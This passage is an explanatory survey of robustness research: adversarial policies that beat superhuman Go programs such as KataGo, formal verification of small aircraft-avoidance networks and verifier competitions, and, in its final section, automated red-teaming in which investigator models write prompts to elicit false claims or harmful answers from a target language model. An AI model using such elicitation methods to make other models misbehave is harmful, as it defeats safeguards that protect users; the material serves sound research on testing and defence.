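Even the best image classifiers mislabel some ordinary photographs, so their failures under attack might just reflect limited ability. Programs that play the board game Go offer a cleaner test, because the strongest play far better than any human and an opponent can attack them only by making legal moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversarial policy, which is a player optimized only to beat one particular opponent.

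In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to control more of the board. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group. A player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it.

KataGo's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. KataGo then searches through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human above 128 visits. At 512 visits, they estimate that its rating is more than 600 points above the best human's, which implies winning about 97% of games against that player. They extrapolated these estimates from matches between programs.

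### Training against a frozen copy

KataGo learned by self-play, in which one network plays both sides and learns from both. Wang and colleagues instead used what they call victim-play, in which the adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. The adversary's network was much smaller than KataGo's and started with random weights.

The adversary also searches ahead. At a position $x$ where it is the adversary's turn, the search follows the move to the position $c$ with the highest value of

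$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\, \pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)},$$

where $\bar V(c)$ is the average estimated result among the positions already examined beyond $c$, $\pi(c)$ is the probability the adversary's network gives to the move, and $S$ counts the positions examined so far. The fraction shrinks as the search spends more time on a move, so promising moves that it has neglected get a turn. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much this matters.

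The adversary's search draws KataGo's replies from KataGo's own network, whereas an ordinary search would choose them by the same rule as its own moves. The attacker must be able to run that network on any position but doesn't need its weights. The method models KataGo as playing without search, which underestimates its strength, but the attack still worked.

An untrained adversary would lose every game against the full KataGo and learn little, so it first played against an early version from KataGo's training. Each time it won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version. Finally, it played against the latest version with more and more search.

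A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained exploited this rule by getting KataGo to pass while behind on points, and it beat the version without search in 99.9% of games. They then patched KataGo so that it could not pass too early. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version, but the patch created a new weakness because KataGo now had to move in some positions where any move loses stones.

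Training a new adversary against the patched version produced a much stronger attack. It also worked against unpatched KataGo, winning all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search and 97% of games at 4,096 visits per move. It won 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, which takes KataGo over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so the true rate at ten million visits could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%.

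Training this adversary took 2,223 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor, here a V100, running for a day), about 14% of what Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo's training took. The adversary played about a million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million.

Like any search, this one gives only a lower bound on how often KataGo loses to its worst possible opponent. Nobody can compute the exact figure, because Go has around $10^{172}$ possible positions.

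### A ring that KataGo fails to save

The adversary starts the attack with a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a connected ring of its own. The adversary then surrounds the ring and gradually fills the empty points next to it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the group inside, which has few empty points next to it and cannot escape. Instead it plays elsewhere, and the adversary captures the whole ring.

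For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to prevent it.

Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal calculations on two positions that differed by one stone, which completed the ring in one position and broke it in the other. A few components in one of the later layers responded very differently. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the same components, so they probably contribute to the misjudgement, but these findings don't explain how the misjudgement arises.

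### Amateurs beat the adversary

The adversary beats KataGo, but it plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs who would lose to KataGo. This is good evidence that the adversary exploits a specific weakness in KataGo, because a generally stronger player would beat the amateurs too.

People can also use the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot that someone else was running online. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

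Other programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low partly because its search still simulated KataGo's moves instead of theirs. Pelrine beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and other people have used the attack to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

### Training on the known positions

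In December 2022, KataGo's developer David Wu set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions where the ring attack was under way. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

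*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions and two other repairs. The table gives the results and the training each adversary needed beyond that of the adversary it started from. The last column gives the total computation used to train the adversary as a percentage of that used to train its opponent. This column uses newer estimates of KataGo's training compute, so the original attack appears as 10% instead of 14%.

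| Opponent | Attack | Adversary's win rate (opponent's visits) | Extra training, GPU-days | Total, share of opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | Ring | 97% (4,096) | 2,223 | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023, known positions | Ring | 47% (4,096) | 1,155 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, known positions | Ring | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 1,098 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, known positions | Gift | 91% (512) | 1,697 | 6% |
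| KataGo, May 2024, known positions | Ring | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 293 | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, last of the series | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 1,005 | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 1,237 | 5% |
| New program with a transformer | Ring | 78% (65,536) | 409 | 467% |

In the "gift" attack, which doesn't use a ring, the adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly offers it two stones (*Beyond the Board*, 2024). The adversary captures them, and KataGo plays as if it could then capture a stone back. But that would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid, so the adversary can play at a key point and rescue a group that had seemed lost. The attack works even though KataGo trained under this rule and its network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids.

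Wu added positions from the gift attack and the newer ring attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the gift adversary's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0%, and the ring adversary's from 65% to 3%. Another ring adversary, which builds a larger, longer ring, then won most of its games after only 293 more GPU-days of training.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also tried to repair KataGo by repeating the cycle themselves. In each round, they trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo won the great majority of its games against every adversary it had trained against. It had also become slightly weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the original version when both used 4,096 visits.

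The adversary from the final round, which KataGo had not trained against, still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. It slightly changed the group inside the ring, which would hardly matter to a human defender.

A separately trained adversary won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and a third adversary had almost the same problem. If these two had been the only tests, the repair would have looked successful at 4,096 visits. Their training had stalled, but this was weak evidence that no better attack existed, because the original adversary had also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

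### A different network architecture

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule might fail for large groups. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Training took 563 GPU-days, and the program reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

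The original adversary, which plays worse than an amateur and had never trained against the new program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After 409 more GPU-days of training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits, where the new program should be superhuman. The adversary used several times as much computation in total as the new program, mostly because its total included the original attack on KataGo.

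In one position on a small 11-by-11 board, Black was winning, but the program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. The weakness therefore doesn't depend on a convolutional network or a very large ring, though a much deeper transformer might avoid it.

### Many games against a fixed opponent

A defender could reply that these attacks are unrealistic. The adversary needed about a million games against a copy of KataGo that never changed, and few real opponents would allow that.

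However, the attacker can play those games in private rather than against the real target, because anyone can download KataGo. Once the attack exists, a person can learn it from a few game records and use it on other programs. Pelrine also beat the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits on his third attempt at imitating the ring attack developed against its successor. Other attacks were harder to copy. One took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits, and he never got the gift attack to work at 256 visits or more.

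The objection is stronger against a program that keeps learning. Wu's update made two attacks nearly useless within months, and over the nine rounds, the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defences. But each defence worked only after someone had found the attack and shown it to the defender. Attacks can also succeed against a changing target, as one ring adversary did when it trained for months against successive KataGo releases and kept winning until its own positions entered KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update while an attacker is still searching, but did not test any.

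### Capability and worst-case reliability

The attack on KataGo shows that superhuman average play doesn't guarantee reliable play. Tseng and colleagues call a Go program "human-robust" if it never loses a game that an ordinary skilled player, taking over at the right moment, would consistently have won. This standard doesn't require perfection, but none of the repaired programs meets it, because even an amateur would know how to save the ring.

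It is harder to tell whether the fault lies in self-play or in neural networks more generally, because all the programs in these tests learned mainly by self-play or closely resembled programs that did. An idealised form of self-play leads, in theory, to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but a real program that only plays itself may never attack a ring, and so never discover that it misjudges rings. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, now that they have ruled out the convolutional network.

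A lack of examples can't be the whole explanation, though. KataGo saw many ring attacks during the nine rounds and still failed on slight variations, while people who understand one ring attack can usually defend against them all. The way these networks generalise also seems to be part of the problem. A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about the attack, asked whether KataGo had one or two fixable bugs or an endless supply of them. The evidence so far falls between the two. Most of the effective attacks are versions of the ring, but nobody in these studies managed to remove that weakness completely.

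The transformer program and a convolutional one trained for comparison became more vulnerable to the ring attack as they grew stronger at ordinary Go. More search usually helped, but not enough to remove the weakness.

On very small boards, the adversaries never won with a ring or a gift. Wu considers Go on an 8 by 8 board tentatively solved, so KataGo may play too well there to lose to these attacks. But the adversaries played few of their training games on boards that small, so they may not have trained enough to find attacks that work there.

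Similar attacks exist outside Go. Before the work on KataGo, researchers had trained adversarial policies against simulated humanoid robots, but those robots performed below human level. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes attacks on models that generate moves in a board game. One attacker considers each of its legal moves and chooses the one that maximises

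$$\max_{b\,\notin\, W} M(b),$$

where $W$ is the set of legal replies and $M(b)$ is the probability that the model replies with $b$. The attacker thus steers the model towards an illegal move, which anyone can confirm from the rules without judging whether it was a blunder.

Attacking strong programs that learned in other ways would be a better test of whether self-play causes the gaps. Tseng and colleagues name several candidates, including methods that train against a varied population of opponents and DeepNash, which learned the board game Stratego by a method designed to approach an unexploitable strategy. If such programs resisted equally intensive attacks, that would suggest the gaps come mainly from how KataGo learned.

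## Exact verification of neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

Researchers can prove that a small network with only a few inputs has no weaknesses, but nobody can do this for a Go program. The best-known examples are 45 research networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft (the intruder).

Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for the advisories "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks the system uses.

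In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked ten properties that these networks should have. One is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score when the intruder is close, directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The property specifies a range for each of the five inputs and must hold for every combination of values within those ranges. Testing every combination of 100 values per input would take ten billion runs and still leave gaps between the tested points.

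### Why the problem is hard

A neuron in these networks adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$\operatorname{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z).$$

If we knew for every neuron whether its sum was positive or negative, the network would reduce to a linear function. We could then use linear programming, a standard method, to check quickly whether that function breaks the property. But 300 neurons have $2^{300}$ combinations of signs, a number with 91 digits. Most combinations never occur for any input, but a verifier has to rule them out.

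Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a network has a counterexample is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a method that could always quickly find one or show that none exists would also lead to fast methods for thousands of other problems, and nobody has found a fast method for any of them. One of these problems is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, with conditions such as "A or not B or C".

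It is easy to see how a network can encode 3-SAT. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The condition "A or not B or C" fails only if A is 0, B is 1 and C is 0, so the neuron

$$\operatorname{ReLU}(B-A-C)$$

outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 otherwise. A network with one such neuron per condition can add up the failures and subtract the total from 1. Its output is then 1 only if every condition holds. A few more neurons produce a second output that is positive unless every input is exactly 0 or 1. Asking whether any input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0 is the same as asking whether the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

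NP-completeness concerns the hardest instances, so a verifier may still do well on networks that people train in practice. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' verifier, avoids considering separate cases for as long as it can. It extends the simplex method for linear programming and treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables.

Reluplex first finds values that satisfy all the linear constraints, even if some neurons' outputs aren't what the ReLU would give. For example, a neuron might have −3 going in and 2 coming out, when the ReLU would output 0. Reluplex corrects one of the two numbers, then adjusts the other variables to satisfy the linear constraints again. If the same neuron keeps needing correction, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one in which the value going in is at least zero and one in which it is at most zero. The search ends when the values satisfy every linear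 constraint and every ReLU, which gives a counterexample, or when every case leads to a contradiction, which proves that no counterexample exists.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the original checks took from seconds to days and that some did not finish.

### Bounds and splits, worked by hand

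Most of the leading verifiers now use bound propagation, which calculates limits on each neuron's value from the limits on the layer before. A network with one input and two neurons shows how this works:

$$y=\operatorname{ReLU}(x)+\operatorname{ReLU}(-x),\qquad -1\le x\le 1.$$

This is the absolute value of $x$, so its true maximum is 1. Interval arithmetic, the simplest kind of bound propagation, bounds each neuron separately. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the resulting bound is $y\le 2$. This bound is correct but loose, because $y$ could reach 2 only if $x$ were 1 and −1 at the same time.

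Linear bounds avoid this by keeping track of $x$. Between −1 and 1, the graph of each ReLU lies on or below the straight line that joins its endpoints:

$$\operatorname{ReLU}(x)\le\frac{1+x}{2},\qquad \operatorname{ReLU}(-x)\le\frac{1-x}{2}.$$

When we add the two bounds, $x$ cancels out and leaves $y\le 1$.

Splitting on the sign of $x$ gives the same answer. If $x$ is at least 0, then $\operatorname{ReLU}(-x)$ is 0 and $y$ equals $x$, which is at most 1. If $x$ is at most 0, then $\operatorname{ReLU}(x)$ is 0 and $y$ equals $-x$, which is also at most 1.

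For many networks, linear bounds alone are not enough. Consider

$$y=\operatorname{ReLU}(x)-2\operatorname{ReLU}(x-0.5)$$

over the same range of $x$. The output rises to 0.5 at $x=0.5$ and then falls back to 0. Suppose we want to prove that it never exceeds 0.6. Because the network subtracts $\operatorname{ReLU}(x-0.5)$, an upper bound on $y$ needs a lower bound on this neuron. Any line $\alpha(x-0.5)$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 will do, so

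$$y\le\frac{1+x}{2}-2\alpha(x-0.5).$$

The largest value of the right-hand side is 1 if $\alpha=0$ and 3 if $\alpha=1$. The best choice is $\alpha=1/4$, which gives 0.75. This is still above 0.6, so a verifier that used only linear bounds would have to return "unknown".

Splitting at $x=0$ proves that the output $y$ is at most 0.5. For negative $x$, both neurons output 0, so $y$ is 0. For positive $x$, $\operatorname{ReLU}(x)$ is $x$, and with $\alpha=1/2$ the bound becomes $x-(x-0.5)$, or 0.5.

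This combination is called branch and bound. The verifier calculates bounds, and if they are too loose to prove the specification, it splits the problem in two and calculates tighter bounds for each part. It continues until it has proven the specification for every part, found a counterexample or run out of time. For networks with few inputs, such as those for ACAS Xu, the verifier can split the range of an input. Image classifiers have thousands of inputs, so verifiers usually split on the sign of a neuron's sum instead. Once every sign is fixed, the network is linear and the bounds can be exact, so branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks.

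α,β-CROWN, the most successful verifier of this kind, takes the first part of its name from adjustable slopes like the $\alpha$ above. It tunes them for all the neurons together by following the gradient. The β stands for further adjustable numbers, which let the bounds take account of the splits made so far. Because these calculations resemble ordinary neural network calculations, α,β-CROWN can work on many cases at once on a graphics processor.

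### How much verifiers can prove

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. Each task consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. In 2025, a verifier earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing for "unknown" or running out of time, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers ran every verifier on rented computers of equal cost. They usually didn't know the right answers, so if two verifiers disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to supply a working counterexample.

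The tasks were grouped into benchmarks, each with a total time limit of six hours. One benchmark checked four of the ACAS Xu properties on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each, for a total of 186 tasks. Each task had a limit of 116 seconds, although some of the original checks had taken days.

The table gives the results for the 16 benchmarks in the main part of the 2025 competition. A verifier's score on each benchmark was its points as a percentage of the best verifier's, so the highest possible total was 1,600.

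| Verifier | Score | Proven | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 926 | 946 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 747 | 354 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 810 | 786 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 |

SobolBox's 1,122 "proofs" are really guesses, because it only samples inputs and looks for extreme outputs. Its developer describes them as high-confidence but unsound.

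α,β-CROWN won again in July 2026, when the main part had grown to 24 benchmarks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came a close second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had produced it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

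The results of SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, suggest that much of this success depends on branch and bound. SuperSimple runs PGD, the standard gradient attack, and then tries linear bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. It ran without a graphics processor, which may explain part of the gap.

Success rates like the winner's 94% depend on which tasks people submit. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, used α,β-CROWN to check six image classifiers that he had trained to be easy to verify, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of the 60,000 images. The table shows his four classifiers for the small photographs in CIFAR-10.

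| Allowed change per colour value | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Proven correct | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 255 steps | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2 of 255 steps | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8 of 255 steps | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8 of 255 steps | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At 8 steps, the standard network has a higher proven accuracy than the 32.24% listed on the RobustBench leaderboard. At 2 steps, the wide network is more accurate on unaltered images but has a lower proven accuracy. This doesn't show it is less robust, because the verifier timed out on about 8 percentage points more of its images, which is more than the difference in proven accuracy.

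### The distance to frontier models

The networks in the 2025 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest was VGG-16, an image classifier, and some of its tasks allowed changes to only a single pixel. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, over 1,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Leading developers rarely publish the sizes of their current models.

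Besides being larger, language models are transformers, which contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The competition included two transformer-based image classifiers, each with at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers used only two or three layers and replaced one of the usual operations to make verification easier.

Another benchmark, safeNLP, concerns text, but the network being verified has only about 4,000 parameters. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the small network then sorts the sentence into one of two classes, for example whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The benchmark's designers generated variations of each sentence and drew a box around the resulting points. A proof covers every point in the box, but a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside it. The proof also does not cover the language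 model that produces the numbers.

### Why a proof can fail on a real computer

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers with unlimited precision. A computer rounds the result after almost every operation, so it runs a slightly different function.

Rounding also means that the order of operations matters. The common 32-bit format for numbers stores 24 significant binary digits, so near $10^8$ it can represent only multiples of 8. If a computer calculates $10^8+1$ in this format, it rounds the answer back to $10^8$. Hence

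$$(10^8+1)-10^8=0,\qquad\text{but}\qquad(10^8-10^8)+1=1.$$

In 64-bit arithmetic, both give 1.

Neurons add up many terms, and graphics processors split each sum among parallel units. The order of the additions can differ between machines, and sometimes between runs on the same machine.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that careful rounding within the verifier does not solve this problem. Such a verifier rounds its upper bounds up and its lower bounds down, so that the exact answer always lies between them. If it calculates $10^8-10^8+1$ from left to right, it needs no rounding and gets exactly 1. This is correct for real numbers, but a computer that adds the terms in another order can output 0, so a proof that is sound for the mathematical network may not hold for the network as it runs.

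Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that such differences can invalidate a proof. They looked for images that a complete verifier could only just prove robust, and found changes covered by the proof that made the running network misclassify them. According to Szász and colleagues, Jia and Rinard's method works only if the verifier and the running network use different numerical precision. They built test networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or order of the calculations. Every verifier they tested gave bounds that these networks violated when run.

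These are deliberate attacks, and rounding usually matters much less in an ordinary network. If a computer adds $n$ terms $t_1,\dots,t_n$ in 32-bit arithmetic and rounds each sum to the nearest available number, then whatever the order, the total error is at most about

$$(n-1)\times 2^{-24}\times\sum_{i=1}^{n}|t_i|.$$

For a neuron that adds 50 terms whose sizes total 100, this is about 0.0003. An error that small can change the decision only if two outputs are almost equal. But for $10^8+1-10^8$, the same formula gives about 24, which is far larger than the true answer of 1. The danger is therefore greatest in networks where very large numbers cancel, and someone who wants to deceive a verifier can build such a network.

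### Wrong answers in the competition

Verifiers can also be wrong because of bugs. These mistakes are hard to detect because an unsound verifier returns "proven" just as a sound one does. In the competition, a false proof is usually discovered only if another program finds a counterexample, so a false proof about a network whose counterexamples are hard to find will probably go unnoticed.

SoundnessBench, a benchmark designed by the α,β-CROWN team, contains networks with known counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding. In the 2025 version every task had a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably indicated a bug. Another benchmark uses 100 networks that encode 3-SAT problems, half of which have a solution, so the correct answers are also known in advance.

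In the 2025 competition, some counterexamples broke the specification on the machine where a verifier found them but not on the machine that checked them, because of rounding. The organisers had not seen this problem in earlier years. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the results twice. They first accepted only counterexamples that broke the specification on the checking machine, and then also accepted those that came within one millionth of breaking it. The table gives the number of wrong answers under each rule, including claimed violations without a valid counterexample.

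| Verifier | Wrong answers, exact rule | Wrong answers, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |

For every verifier in the table, the number of accepted proofs fell by as much as the number of wrong answers rose. The tolerance therefore turned results that had counted as correct proofs into wrong answers.

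Some of those proofs may still have been correct. As Ladner and colleagues explain, allowing a tolerance changes what is being checked. A specification can hold exactly even if some input comes within a millionth of violating it, so a verifier that proves the specification and one that reports the input can both be right. In 2026, the organisers stopped using such near misses as evidence against another verifier's proof, but a verifier still got full points for a counterexample if the input met the specification exactly and the output was within 0.0001 of a violation.

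Even so, the 2026 competition recorded 94 wrong answers for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. A new entry, Agate, had 955, which its developer blames partly on a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The totals do not separate false proofs from missing or invalid counterexamples.

### Two ways to make proofs more trustworthy

A verifier can account for rounding by widening its bounds at every layer by the error that the formula above gives. The bounds would then cover every order of addition, provided that the hardware rounds as the formula assumes. However, the verifier would be unable to prove some true specifications with these wider bounds. For a network in which huge numbers cancel out, it would return "unknown", which is the right answer if the result depends on the machine.

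PyRAT's developers say it already accounts for rounding, although in 2026 they claimed this only for ordinary processors, not graphics processors. Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound when the order of operations varies unpredictably, and argue that achieving this would take much more computation. They also mention the option of running the network in fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a multiple of the same small step, so the rounding error has a known limit.

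To guard against bugs, a verifier can write out its proof for a separate, much simpler program to check. For the network $\operatorname{ReLU}(x)-2\operatorname{ReLU}(x-0.5)$, the proof would consist of the split at $x=0$ and the slope $\alpha=1/2$ for positive $x$. The checker would confirm that the two cases cover every input and that the bound in each is at most 0.6. This check would not depend on how the verifier found the split or the slope, so a bug in that search could not make a false proof pass.

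Several research groups are working on such proofs, and the competition's organisers hope to require them eventually. They would be especially useful for programs like Vibecheck, whose code was mostly not written by people. Vibecheck had no recorded mistakes in 2026, but this means only that no other entry refuted one of its proofs. A checked proof could still be wrong about the running network if the checker treats the network as a function of real numbers.

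### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Each ACAS Xu property concerns a single advisory, but an aircraft avoids a collision through a series of advisories, and each changes the situation in which the network must choose the next. To verify the whole encounter, a program must start with a set of possible situations, bound the network's outputs, and calculate every situation that could follow one step later. It must then repeat this for each further step.

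*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four programs on 12 problems of this kind. One problem uses VerticalCAS, a related system that tells pilots to climb or descend rather than turn. VerticalCAS issues a new advisory every second. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and each network has five layers of 20 neurons.

In the test, the aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and is descending towards the intruder's altitude. In 25 seconds, the two will no longer be separated horizontally. The specification requires their altitudes to differ by more than 100 feet at the end of each of the first ten seconds, no matter which acceleration the pilot chooses from those each advisory allows.

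None of the programs checked every sequence of choices the pilot could make. With up to three accelerations allowed each second, there are as many as $3^{10}$, or 59,049, sequences. CORA and CROWN-Reach instead used two fixed rules. Under the first, the pilot always picks the middle acceleration. Under the second, called the worst case, the pilot always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. Both programs got the same results, each in under half a second.

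| Initial rate of descent | Middle acceleration | Worst-case acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 feet per second | Proven | Proven |
| 22.5 feet per second | Proven | Refuted |
| 25.5 feet per second | Refuted | Refuted |
| 28.5 feet per second | Refuted | Refuted |

At 22.5 feet per second, whether the same networks meet the specification depends on how the pilot responds. Even at 19.5 feet per second, the two proofs do not cover all the pilot's choices, because the worst-case rule is based only on the next second, and a different acceleration now might lead to a less helpful advisory later.

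The failures at the two fastest rates are not the networks' fault. If $s$ is the aircraft's height above the intruder, $v$ its rate of descent and $a$ its upward acceleration, then one second later

$$s'=s-v+\tfrac{1}{2}a,\qquad v'=v-a.$$

The strongest upward acceleration any advisory allows is a third of gravity, or 10.7 feet per second squared. With this acceleration, an aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 25.5 feet per second, is still 108.9 feet above it after one second but only 99.5 feet above it after two. Even an aircraft that starts 133 feet above the intruder is only 97.5 feet above it after two seconds if it starts out descending at 28.5 feet per second. So no series of advisories could have met the specification from every starting height.

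The benchmark defines a near mid-air collision as coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The specification covers only vertical distance in the first ten seconds, when the aircraft still have at least 15 seconds before they lose horizontal separation. A violation is therefore not a collision, and a proof does not show that the aircraft will pass each other safely. The model also assumes that the intruder never changes course and that the pilot obeys every advisory immediately.

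Longer and more complicated loops are harder to verify because each step starts from the bounds of the previous one, so any looseness in the bounds can grow. CORA could not verify a controller for docking a spacecraft because its bounds grew too wide, although simulated runs looked stable, and none of the other programs solved that problem either. The controllers were also small, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers.

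Training can make a controller easier to verify. CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller that steers a robot around an obstacle, but only 2.3 seconds to verify one whose training accounted for uncertainty about the robot's state.

The result can also depend on how the model represents the connection between the network and the machine it controls. In one problem, a network balances a pendulum and updates its command every 0.05 seconds. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the network meets its specification. The fourth program, immrax, can only model a network that updates continuously, and under that assumption it found a starting position from which the network fails.

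## Automated search for bad behaviour in language models

The aircraft networks had exact specifications, but nobody can write one for the rule that a chatbot should not encourage people to harm themselves, because neither the relevant prompts nor the forbidden answers have an exact definition. For rules like this, developers depend on searching for violations.

Text also makes searching harder. An attack on an image classifier follows the gradient in many small steps, but a word can't be changed by a small amount. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 word fragments, there are $10^{100}$ possible prompts of only 20 fragments. Most are gibberish, and there is no precise rule for which ones a real user might type, whereas a limit on pixel changes defines exactly which images count. Checking the result is harder too. A program can easily detect that a label has changed from "cat" to "dog", but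 deciding whether a paragraph encourages self-harm requires reading it. A search produces far more answers than people can read, so a second language model, called the judge, usually reads them instead.

Language models can also write the tests. In 2022, Anthropic's *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* described test questions that language models had written and labelled. Crowdworkers agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. Later methods adapt their prompts to the model they are testing.

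### Investigator agents

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco, trains language models to search for failures in other language models. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. One model, the investigator, writes prompts to test another, the target. In the paper's experiments, both were versions of Llama-3.1 8B, a small model whose weights anyone can download.

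The user describes a behaviour with a question about the target's response and the answer that would count as success. To look for false claims, Li and colleagues asked whether the response supported common misconceptions from a public test called TruthfulQA, such as the belief that bulls become angry when they see red. This gave 3,600 descriptions. Another 3,804 came from the standard American manual of mental disorders and covered behaviour such as having unwanted thoughts and trying to suppress them through repetitive actions.

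Training the investigator to go straight from a description to a prompt worked badly, so Li and colleagues split the task in two. One model writes a response that would fit the description, and another writes a prompt likely to make the target give that response. If $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $m$ the target's probabilities and $p$ the investigator's, the second model should maximise the average over its own prompts of

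$$\log m(y\mid x)\;+\;\beta_2\log m(x)\;-\;\beta_1\log p(x\mid y).$$

The first term rewards prompts that make the response likely. The second rewards prompts that read like ordinary text, since the target gives gibberish a very low probability. The third penalises prompts that the investigator already writes often, which pushes it towards variety. If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are both 1, the best possible investigator follows Bayes' rule,

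$$p(x\mid y)=\frac{m(x)\,m(y\mid x)}{\sum_{x'}m(x')\,m(y\mid x')}.$$

It would propose each prompt with the probability that this prompt produced the response, assuming prompts are drawn from the target's own distribution of text.

Training has three steps:

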